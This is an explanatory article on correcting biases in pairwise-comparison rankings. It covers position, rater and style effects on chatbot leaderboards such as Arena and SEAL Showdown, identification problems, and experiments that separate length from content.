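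Another model that Shejole and colleagues tested includes bias as a term added to the quality gap. The term represents a rater's pull towards or away from a group of items, such as photos of men. This model put 68.2% of the pairs of reading passages and 79.1% of the pairs of photos in the right order, barely better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It also became much less accurate when the researchers added spammers to the age data. Its bias terms apply to groups of items, so it couldn't represent a rater who always clicks left. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether an added term or a mixture better describes position bias. To find out, researchers would need to give both models the same features and test them on pairs with known quality gaps, from very small to obvious.

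## How do chatbot leaderboards adjust for length and formatting?

FactorBT estimates separate biases for every rater, which requires many choices from each one. Public chatbot leaderboards collect a huge number of votes, but most voters cast only a few. Their operators therefore use a simpler correction, adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model and assuming every voter responds to these features in the same way.

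### From votes to scores

The best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, which has since been renamed Arena. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for whichever answer they prefer. Visitors can also declare a tie or call both answers bad.

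Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena limits how often the same question counts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also drops conversations in which visitors try to identify the chatbot (under 4%) and votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

A Bradley-Terry fit then gives each chatbot a score. Some chatbots appear in far more comparisons than others, so the fit gives extra weight to votes on the rarer ones. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a chatbot joins the leaderboard, but rankings based on part of the data can use far fewer. On one page of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a chatbot with 179 votes ranked first, though its margin of error allowed any rank from 1st to 38th.

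### One coefficient for each style feature

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control. It covers four features of an answer: its length in tokens (words or parts of words), and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature gets its own coefficient in the Bradley-Terry model:

logarithm of the odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

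Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. An order term works the same way, except that position has only two values.

To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33. The second value is 17 times the first, although the gap is 20 tokens in both pairs. LMSYS then rescales all four features so that their coefficients are comparable.

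This formula suits length better than formatting. If one answer has headings and the other has none, the result is 1, the highest possible value, whether the first answer has one heading (1/1) or twenty (20/20).

The model can estimate the effect of length because a chatbot's answer is longer than its opponent's on some questions and shorter on others. Suppose A beats B 62% of the time when A's answer is one unit longer, and 50% of the time when it is one unit shorter. In logits these are 0.5 and 0, so A's lead is the midpoint, 0.25, and the coefficient for length is also 0.25. If A writes the longer answer 80% of the time, it wins 60% of all votes, and its estimated lead without style control would be 0.40.

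LMSYS fitted the model with different sets of features:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. Using one standard deviation more lists would raise an answer's chance of winning by less than a percentage point.

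The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length to its ranking model. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so much of the apparent preference for lists may have been a preference for longer answers. LMSYS warns that length may also reflect quality, for example when an answer is longer because it explains its reasoning.

### How the 2024 ranking changed

The table shows some chatbots' overall ranks in August 2024. Several could share a rank if their scores were too close to separate.

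| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May version) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, the small versions of larger models, dropped the most after the adjustment for length and formatting. Many users had been puzzled that GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the adjusted ranking was closer to their impressions. That is mildly encouraging, but their own tastes in style may have influenced those impressions.

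Adjusting for formatting moved some chatbots further than adjusting for length did, even though the formatting coefficients are smaller. A chatbot's score changes by roughly the coefficient times the average difference between its answers and its opponents'. Claude 3 Opus probably used much less formatting than its rivals but wrote only slightly shorter answers. When the model adjusts for formatting alone, the formatting coefficients also include part of the effect of length.

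In LMSYS's figures, Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall after the adjustment and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard questions, although LMSYS writes that it too rose substantially.

### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the adjustment. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted each answer's tone into one of five levels, from very negative to very positive.

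| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |

Length still had the largest effect, and emoji made almost no difference once the ranking model included tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose style is plainer, rose.

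The effect of tone looks much larger in the raw results. Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time. But these percentages don't adjust for length or for which chatbot wrote the answer, so they may partly reflect better chatbots writing more positive answers. Rescaling could also shrink the coefficient of a rare tone, even if that tone had a large effect when it appeared.

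Tone is also hard to separate from content. LMArena's example of a negative answer scolds the user for an unnecessary detail in a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong. Its example of a very negative answer correctly tells a user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. A voter could reasonably reject the first answer and choose the second based on accuracy alone.

Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Arena thinks this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. For those requests, correcting for tone would remove some of the credit the chatbot earned by doing what the user asked.

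### What Arena's default ranking controls for

LMArena planned to extend the tone and emoji adjustment to every category, but its changelog lists no such change between July 2025, when it starts, and late October 2026. The vote data that LMArena (2025) released in July 2025 contain only length and formatting counts for style control.

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The controlled version is almost certainly the default for text. In August 2025 Arena announced that the search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, because style had different effects there. This suggests that the other rankings defaulted to style control. The 2026 bug report *Text style control is out of sync*, by andreferretti, also treats the text ranking on Arena's site as the style-controlled one. At the end of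 2026, the default text ranking appears to adjust for length, headings, lists and bold text, but not for emoji or tone.

Arena has since added corrections for two biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began converting 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen chatbots, and in May it began counting those votes. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured chatbots from the company whose chatbot had written the earlier part of the conversation. The text, vision, search and document rankings now include a coefficient for each effect.

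The company advantage may reflect better answers rather than bias. In the July 2025 data, Google's Gemini models did worse later in a conversation, but the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. Perhaps a chatbot writes better when it continues text like its own. Someone who uses the same company's chatbot for a whole conversation would benefit from that, but it makes sense to remove the advantage when comparing chatbots on equal terms.

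### Length and waiting time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown compares the chatbot a person is already using with a rival. Users can decline a comparison only before either answer appears, so they can't decline because they dislike an answer.

When the left answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the right one, it won 67% of the time, and when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, it won 20%. If the two sides are otherwise alike, these figures imply that 13% of comparisons with this length gap were ties. These are raw results, so they also reflect which chatbots tend to write long answers.

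Scale AI's ranking model has terms for the chatbot already in the conversation and for the order of the answers. Its style control adds terms for the differences in length, number of formatting elements and loading time. Unlike Arena, Scale AI measures the length difference as the plain difference in tokens, so a 20-token gap counts the same between two short answers as between two long ones.

The table gives each chatbot's rank with different style features in the model:

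| Chatbot | No style control | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, mainly because of its long answers. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when the model adjusted only for formatting. Scale AI had noticed that o3's answers often lacked proper formatting, but chose not to instruct o3 to add any. The correction makes sense here even for people who like formatting, because a single instruction might have fixed the problem.

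Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they subconsciously took the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, loading time works like a source cue, because users infer from it how the chatbot produced the answer.

But Scale AI also warns that a factor missing from its model could explain the preference. One candidate is the extra reasoning that some chatbots do before they answer. Claude models with this reasoning turned on beat the same models without it on difficult questions, but not consistently on easier ones. On a hard question, users may prefer a slower answer because the extra reasoning made it better. Adjusting for loading time would then penalise useful reasoning.

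Scale AI could settle this fairly easily by adding a random delay of a few seconds to one of the two answers, without changing its text. If users still preferred the slower answer, the wait itself would be the cause.

### Do voters want the same things?

Style control gives each feature one coefficient for all voters, so it represents individual voters less well the more their tastes differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. It then measured how well each user's ranking matched the overall one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

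Gârbacea and colleagues found an average of 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, under which 57% of users scored below 0.1. They conclude that the overall leaderboard is actively misleading for most people.

The data are too few to support that conclusion. These users asked an average of 59 questions each, and the study covers 20 chatbots, so a typical user judged each chatbot about six times. An exactly average chatbot will usually win between one and five of six comparisons. Even if all 115 people had identical tastes, their personal rankings would differ a lot by chance.

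The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 also suggests a problem with the estimates, since the same people cast the same votes in both cases. Gârbacea and colleagues think the Bradley-Terry model may capture individual tastes better, but its scores are also more affected by chance. A chatbot that has won its only two comparisons can get an extremely high Bradley-Terry score, while the Elo method they used adds at most 32 points per win.

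A better check would be to split each person's votes in half and rank the chatbots separately from each half. If tastes differ, a person's two rankings should match each other more closely than they match other people's.

Gârbacea and colleagues tried to predict individual rankings from the topics and writing style of people's questions. For 18 users left out of the training data, the predictions had 35% less error than the average ranking when using Elo scores, and 12% less when using Bradley-Terry. This is some evidence of real differences between users, but the researchers also used those 18 users to choose the design of their prediction models, which makes the results look better than they would on new people. The votes are also old, dating from April–June 2023 according to a public copy of the data, subygan's *chatbot_arena_conversations*.

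The study doesn't measure whether people disagree about length or formatting. Other evidence suggests that they do, or at least that their preferences depend on the task. Arena found that style had different effects in search, some users want to be insulted, and the experts in Wu and Aji's study cared far more about factual errors than the crowd workers did.

### What one coefficient hides

Suppose half of voters prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones. An answer that is one unit longer gains 0.75 logits with the first group and loses 0.25 with the second. When two chatbots are equally good, the longer answer wins 68% of the first group's votes and 44% of the second's. It therefore wins 56% of all votes, and the model estimates a length coefficient of about 0.24.

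That figure describes neither group. Correcting with it removes only a third of the effect of length in the first group's votes. In the second group, long answers had already lost votes for being long, and the correction takes away more points, which makes the bias worse. The two errors roughly cancel if both groups judge the same mix of chatbots and questions, but not in a ranking for, say, programming questions if most of the people who ask those prefer short answers.

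Fitting a coefficient for each voter, as some models do for position, would take more votes than most people cast. In SEAL Showdown, about 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons accounted for 95.3% of the total. Fitting a coefficient for each kind of question is more realistic. LMArena has estimated style effects by category and found them fairly stable between April and July 2025.

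### Does style decide close contests?

Andy Liu (February 2026) argued that the top of Arena's leaderboard had become a "beauty pageant". Liu tried to predict 98,000 votes without using the meaning of the answers, from 11 features that included length, formatting, flattery and hedging.

Liu tested the model's predictions by picking a winning and a losing answer at random and checking how often the model gave the winner the higher chance of winning. It did so 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Length was the strongest predictor. Flattery had no significant effect, although critics often blame it for chatbots' success.

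Liu acknowledges that better chatbots may write longer answers, and so looked at pairs of chatbots whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. For these pairs, knowing which chatbots were competing predicted the winner with only 53% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for style. The coefficient for length also fell by 76%, while paragraphs and bullet points became more important.

The result is much weaker than Liu's conclusion that the better-formatted answer wins when two chatbots are evenly matched. Liu chose these pairs because the chatbots had similar win rates, so their names were bound to predict the winner poorly. And 58.5% is not far above chance. Each of two equally good chatbots will also answer some questions better than the other, and the better answer may often be the one with more detail and clearer paragraphs.

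Liu's analysis also uses the raw votes and doesn't test the style-controlled ranking, which already adjusts for length and most of the formatting features Liu examined. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the uncontrolled ranking.

### Should style count?

Scale AI wants its scores to reflect chatbots' core abilities, and treats length, formatting and waiting time as distortions. LMSYS was less definite. It accepted that people care about style as well as content, and that deciding what to control for is partly a matter of interpretation.

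The case for letting style count is that Arena asks people which answer they prefer. Headings can help readers find what they need, and a longer answer may save a follow-up question. Someone who uses a chatbot without adjusting its style gets that style along with its knowledge, so the ranking without style control is the better guide for them if their tastes resemble the voters'.

The controlled ranking estimates how chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Instructions can change a chatbot's style much more easily than they can improve its reasoning, so this ranking is more useful to someone who will set the style themselves, such as a company that instructs its chatbot to reply in two plain sentences.

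Developers' incentives are another reason to control for style. If longer answers win votes, a company can climb the leaderboard by training its chatbot to write more. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and promised to add the publicly released version, in a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). Style control reduces the reward for such tuning, but only for the features it includes. A developer can still gain from a more cheerful tone, because the default text ranking doesn't appear to adjust for it.

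I think publishing both rankings is the right answer to this dispute, since they answer different questions.

Neither ranking measures accuracy, however. Voters who don't check facts will miss errors in a short, plain answer as easily as in a long one with headings, and adjusting for style can't correct for that. In July 2026 Arena added a way to rank chatbots by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by preference, according to its *Product Changelog*. For readers who care mainly about accuracy, checking the facts directly works better than adjusting votes for style.

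## When can a model tell a cue from real quality?

Order terms, factorBT and style control all divide an item's lead between its quality and some incidental feature. The software always reports a division, even when the votes don't determine one. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A quantity is unidentified if several values would produce exactly the same votes, so that even an unlimited number of votes couldn't settle which value is correct.

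### Two explanations for the same votes

Suppose search engine A's results are better than engine B's by 1 logit, but every rater favours B's page design by 1.5. B then has a net lead of 0.5, and A wins 38% of the time. A would win just as often if its results were worse by 0.5 and nobody cared about design. Other combinations fit too:

| A's true lead | Pull of B's design | A's net lead | A wins |
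|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| −1 | −0.5 (raters dislike it) | −0.5 | 38% |

A million votes would measure the net lead to within about 0.004 logits and still give no reason to prefer one row to another.

To find the right row, a researcher has to change the design without changing the results. If A's results appear in B's design and B's results in A's, the design helps A. A's net lead rises from −0.5 to 2.5 logits, so it wins 92% of the time. The average of the two leads is 1, which is A's true lead, and half the difference between them is 1.5, which is the effect of the design. As with position, the averaging has to be done in logits, not percentages.

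Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove something similar for models of clicks on search results. These models add a relevance score for each result to a number for its rank on the page. If each result always appears at the same rank, we can raise the number for a rank and lower the scores of the results shown there by the same amount without changing any predicted click. Moving some results between ranks lets the model separate relevance from rank, as long as the moves link all the ranks, directly or indirectly.

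Hager and colleagues show that if a model predicts relevance from a result's recorded properties, very similar results at different ranks can be an approximate substitute for exact swaps. This assumes that results with similar properties are similarly relevant. If the recorded properties leave out something important, such as whether a page is accurate, the model may mistake a difference in relevance for an effect of rank.

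### Position, brand and length

Random placement separates position from quality, because it nearly always produces a loop of comparisons whose left-to-right and right-to-left steps don't cancel.

Pairwise comparisons can't separate the effect of a fixed brand from real quality, because the brand effect cancels around any loop of comparisons. If we add 1 for each step from a Google page to a Yandex page and subtract 1 for each step back, the total is zero whenever we return to the starting page. Comparing more pages won't help, and neither will comparing two pages from the same engine, because they share a design.

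The search data that Bugakova and colleagues used to test factorBT have this problem in an extreme form. Every pair compared a Google page with a Yandex page, and no page appeared in the other engine's design. FactorBT is a mixture model, so the addition and subtraction above doesn't apply exactly, but the ambiguity remains. Leaving position aside, suppose every rater judges by quality on half the answers and by design on the other half. If Google's page is better by 1 logit and raters prefer Yandex's design by 1.5 logits, Google wins 46% of the time. It would win equally often if its page were worse by 0.35 logits and raters had no preference between the designs.

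FactorBT can still learn from disagreement between raters. Someone who chooses Yandex for every query, even when almost everyone else chooses Google, is probably responding to the design. The model can't detect a preference this way if all raters share it equally.

Length varies among each chatbot's answers, so a model can estimate its coefficient given enough votes. But the coefficient doesn't separate a preference for length from a preference for the useful detail that longer answers may contain. Suppose voters don't care about length itself, but each extra unit of length usually brings useful detail worth 0.3 logits. The model will estimate a coefficient of 0.3, as it would if the extra text added nothing useful and voters simply liked long answers. If A's answers average one unit longer than B's, style control takes 0.3 logits off A's lead in both cases, even though in the first case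 A earned that lead through real quality.

Adjusting for more features raises the risk of removing real quality along with the cues. In the French Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for vocabulary variety as well as formatting and length. An answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text. But varied vocabulary may come from using precise technical terms, which many voters would count as part of a good answer. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the ranking.

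### What differences between raters reveal

Suppose only half the raters favour B's design by 1.5 logits, and the others ignore it. A wins 38% of the votes from the first half and 73% from the second. Both halves judged the same pages, so the difference of 1.5 logits must come from the raters. But the votes don't show which half is biased. Perhaps A is worse by 0.5, the first half is impartial, and the second half favours A's design. A's estimated lead depends on what we assume:

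| Assumption | A's lead |
|---|---|
| Raters who mostly choose A are impartial | 1 |
| Raters who mostly choose B are impartial | −0.5 |
| Biases average zero across raters | 0.25 |
| The two engines are equally good | 0 |

BARP, a bias-aware ranking model published in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2024, makes an assumption close to the last one. It divides items into groups, such as photos of men and photos of women, and gives each rater k a bias θ_k towards one of them:

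P(i beats j) = f(s_i − s_j + θ_k x)

BARP codes x as in factorBT, to mark which item belongs to that group, but adds the bias to the quality gap in every comparison between the groups. BARP's assumptions are that each rater's bias has a constant strength and that the groups don't differ systematically in true quality.

The formula doesn't enforce that second assumption. If we add 1 to the score of every item in the group and subtract 1 from every rater's bias, all the predictions stay the same. The votes therefore determine how much raters' biases differ, but not their average. BARP's estimate of that average depends on where the fit starts and what steps it takes. The developers start every score and bias at zero, but they also allow random starting values, which could produce a different gap between the groups on each run.

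A test of BARP used 100 simulated items, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and 50 raters who each judged 100 pairs. As the raters' average bias grew, the Bradley-Terry model, CrowdBT and factorBT became less accurate, while BARP's accuracy hardly changed. BARP also recovered individual biases between −5 and 5 with a typical error of about half a logit. But both groups' true scores came from the same distribution, so the simulated data satisfied BARP's assumption that the groups are equal in quality. If one group had really been better, BARP could have mistaken part of that group's lead for bias.

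A test of BARP on real photos is more informative. BARP used crowd workers' judgements of which of two people was older to estimate each worker's tendency to see men as older, without using anyone's true age. Workers with higher estimates more often picked the man when the woman was older, and those with lower estimates more often made the opposite mistake. The estimates were unrelated to errors on same-gender pairs. This is good evidence that BARP can estimate which raters are biased in which direction, which is the part of the bias that can be identified from votes.

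The developers also applied BARP to 1,000 American law students, treating admission test scores, undergraduate grades and first-year law grades as three raters. The ordinary model ranked white students systematically higher than non-white students, and BARP narrowed the gap. The gap may reflect a bias shared by the three measures, or unequal schooling may have left the students differently prepared. BARP can't distinguish between the two, and its developers acknowledge that telling them apart is often difficult.

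*Fair Pairs* (2024) also ranks people from biased comparisons and assumes that everyone is equal in the relevant sense. People may have good moral reasons to assume this when ranking applicants, but it makes no sense when comparing two search engines, because the purpose of the comparison is to find out whether they are equally good.

### Exchanging designs

A design swap supplies the missing information without assuming that the engines are equal or that any rater is impartial. It does assume that a design affects raters equally whichever engine's results it displays. Researchers can check this by comparing both sets of results in A's design and then in B's. If the assumption holds in the worked case, A should win 73% of the time in both. If A's lead is larger in its own design, perhaps because that design suits A's longer summaries, then the size of the lead depends on the design.

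Researchers who only want to know which results are better can skip the swap and always show both in the same design. With the numbers above, the swap needs about 80% more votes to measure A's lead as precisely, because votes provide little information when one side wins 92% of the time. The swap also lets researchers estimate the design's effect on votes, which they need to correct older votes.

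Swapping designs is easy for search results because a program can place them in either template. For a chatbot's answers, someone has to rewrite the text, which may change the content.

### Rewriting the style and keeping the content

Copying out exam scripts by hand kept the students' answers the same. AI can produce such matched versions faster, but it may correct a mistake or change the tone. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues reduced this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) by rewriting each answer twice. To study length, for example, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the longer version. People compared the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting should have been similar in both.

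For each of several features, the researchers collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority choice. The majority preferred the longer version in only 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority (33.7%), and the version with more jargon in only 19 of 91 (20.9%). The margin of error for length is about 10 percentage points either way. Taking the majority also exaggerates the preference, since raters who each chose the longer version 39% of the time would produce about the same result.

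The padded peer reviews gained from their length, but nobody saw them next to the originals. In side-by-side comparisons, extra words seem not to help, which makes it more likely that voters on chatbot leaderboards prefer longer answers partly for their content. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues required their raters to explain each choice in writing, which probably made them read more carefully than a typical leaderboard voter.

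The jargon result shows that an adjustment based on ordinary votes could go badly wrong. In 2,500 pairs from existing preference data, when only one response contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. A correction that treated this as a preference for jargon would penalise chatbots that use it, even though jargon by itself seems to put people off. The comparison isn't exact, since the rewrites came from different questions and often used more jargon than anyone would naturally write.

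The rewrites also changed some of the content. In one of the researchers' examples, the longer version adds that people should exercise at least 30 minutes a day. Raters agreed poorly about length, and the published agreement rate implies that only about one in six of the 89 decisions was unanimous.

### Lawyers and the longer memo

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. Practising lawyers compared pairs of answers and chose the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers might have been responding to length.

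The researchers therefore reversed the difference in length by keeping each excellent answer and having the AI write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the new version was 1,300 words. Twelve of the lawyers returned to make 300 such comparisons. They had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in 43.7% of the new ones.

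The arithmetic from the design swap also applies here. The excellent answers' net lead fell from 0.86 logits to −0.25, which gives a quality lead of 0.30 and a length effect of 0.56. Yang and colleagues calculate in percentage points and attribute about two-thirds of the original lead to length.

That "length effect" may not be a bias, however. In the search example, the swap changes only the design, but here the AI wrote a new answer with several hundred more words. Those words may have included useful legal analysis, which would have improved the weaker answer. Yang and colleagues accept that their method can't separate a bias towards length from an improvement in substance.

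In the original pairs, lawyers chose the better answer about as often when the gap in length was smallest (64.0%) as when it was largest (65.7%). They may have responded mainly to which answer was longer, and less to how much longer it was. If voters do the same, a model that corrects in proportion to the gap will correct small differences too little and large ones too much. Hager and colleagues prove that, in click models, an error in the model's form can bias the scores if the error varies with where the items appear, even when everything is identified.

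*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of AI judges, used a design that could separate length from content more cleanly and would also work with human raters. Some pairs set an answer against a longer version that adds no new facts, and others set a complete answer against a version with part of the content removed. A judge who goes only by length will prefer the longer text in both kinds of pair, but one who goes by content will prefer it only in the second. All five AI judges could recognise the more complete answers, but at least three also favoured the longer versions that added no facts.

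### Pairs with a known answer

Educational testers face a similar problem when they check whether an exam question is unfair to one group of students. If the group does badly on the question, the question may be biased, or the students may know less. Testers usually compare the groups using anchors, questions they trust to be fair. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that when testers are unsure which questions are fair, they may be unable to separate bias from real differences between the groups. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that badly chosen anchors lead testers to flag more fair questions as biased and to miss more biased ones.

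A pair with a known answer can serve as an anchor. The most useful kind shows identical content in two designs. The quality gap is then zero, so any preference must come from the design. In the worked case, B's design would win 82% of the time, which gives the design's effect directly as 1.5 logits.

We learn less about the bias if we know only which item is better, not by how much. If A is better but judgements favour B by 0.5 logits, the pull towards B must be greater than 0.5 logits, but it could be 0.6 or 6. Very easy pairs also tell us little about the size of the bias. If A is better by 5 logits, a pull of 1.5 towards B lowers A's win rate only from 99% to 97%, so a model can get every such pair right with a poor estimate of the bias.

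Bugakova and colleagues' search tests have both limitations, since they compared first pages with fifth pages and intact queries with altered ones. Their strength is that Google was better in one test and Yandex in the other. A method that just penalised Yandex heavily might pass the test where Google was better, but it would probably fail the other.

### Outside measures of quality

Researchers can also compare a corrected ranking with a measure of quality that doesn't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues did this with seven AI benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely.

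| Ranking from Compar:IA votes | Correlation with Epoch Capabilities Index | Correlation with GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.717 | 0.753 |
| Formatting | 0.703 | 0.741 |
| Formatting, length and language | 0.635 | 0.664 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. Lower correlations could mean that the adjustments remove real quality, but none of the changes is statistically significant. Each comparison includes only 10 to 38 chatbots, and many chatbots appear in several comparisons.

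Benchmarks also measure something other than what people vote on. A chatbot can do well on science questions, such as those in GPQA Diamond, but explain its answers badly. If the ranking is meant to reflect which answers people find more helpful, a correction may improve it while making it agree less with GPQA Diamond scores.

A sensible-looking ranking is weak evidence that a correction worked. On Compar:IA's site in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this belief comes from earlier rankings and reputations, and neither chatbot was in the comparison with the Epoch index. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also stayed above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro after the adjustment.

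### Why a better fit proves little

Adding style features to a model improves its predictions of votes, but this shows only that style and votes are correlated. They would be correlated whether headings sway voters or good answers tend to have headings, so better prediction isn't evidence that the model has removed a bias. In Compar:IA's data, adding length and language to the formatting features raised the share of votes the model predicted correctly from 63.5% to 64.2%, but lowered the ranking's correlation with most of the benchmarks.

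Testing the model on new votes doesn't solve the problem, because the new votes contain the same bias. In the worked case, the most accurate prediction is that A will win 38% of the time. A model that ignores design and puts A half a logit behind makes this prediction but gets the quality order wrong. A model that used only A's true lead of 1 logit would predict 73%.

A better test is to change the cue and see whether the corrected lead stays the same. Researchers would fit the correction to ordinary votes, keep its coefficients fixed, and apply it to new votes with the designs swapped. If the estimated design effect is 1.5 logits, A's corrected lead is 1 logit both before and after the swap. If the estimate is only 0.5, A's corrected lead is 0 before the swap and 2 after it, so the correction has failed. For this pair, about 290 votes on each version would be enough to measure the change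 in A's corrected lead to within half a logit.

Researchers testing a correction for length need to check that it removes the effect of empty words without penalising real content. They could cut an important part from a complete answer, then make a third version by padding the cut answer back to the original length. The complete and padded answers are the same length, so comparing them shows how much the missing content is worth. After correction, the complete answer should have the same lead over the short version as it has over the padded one. A smaller lead means the correction has penalised real content, and a larger lead means some of the advantage of length remains.

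In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which introduced LMSYS's style control, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang said they planned randomised trials of length and formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues also recommend such trials for chatbot arenas. An arena could show some visitors an answer with its headings and bold text and others the same answer without them. Trials could also test whether formatting matters less in longer conversations. In Compar:IA's votes, bold text was much more weakly associated with winning when people voted after several exchanges than after one. People who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop, so only a randomised trial can show whether the longer conversation itself caused the difference.
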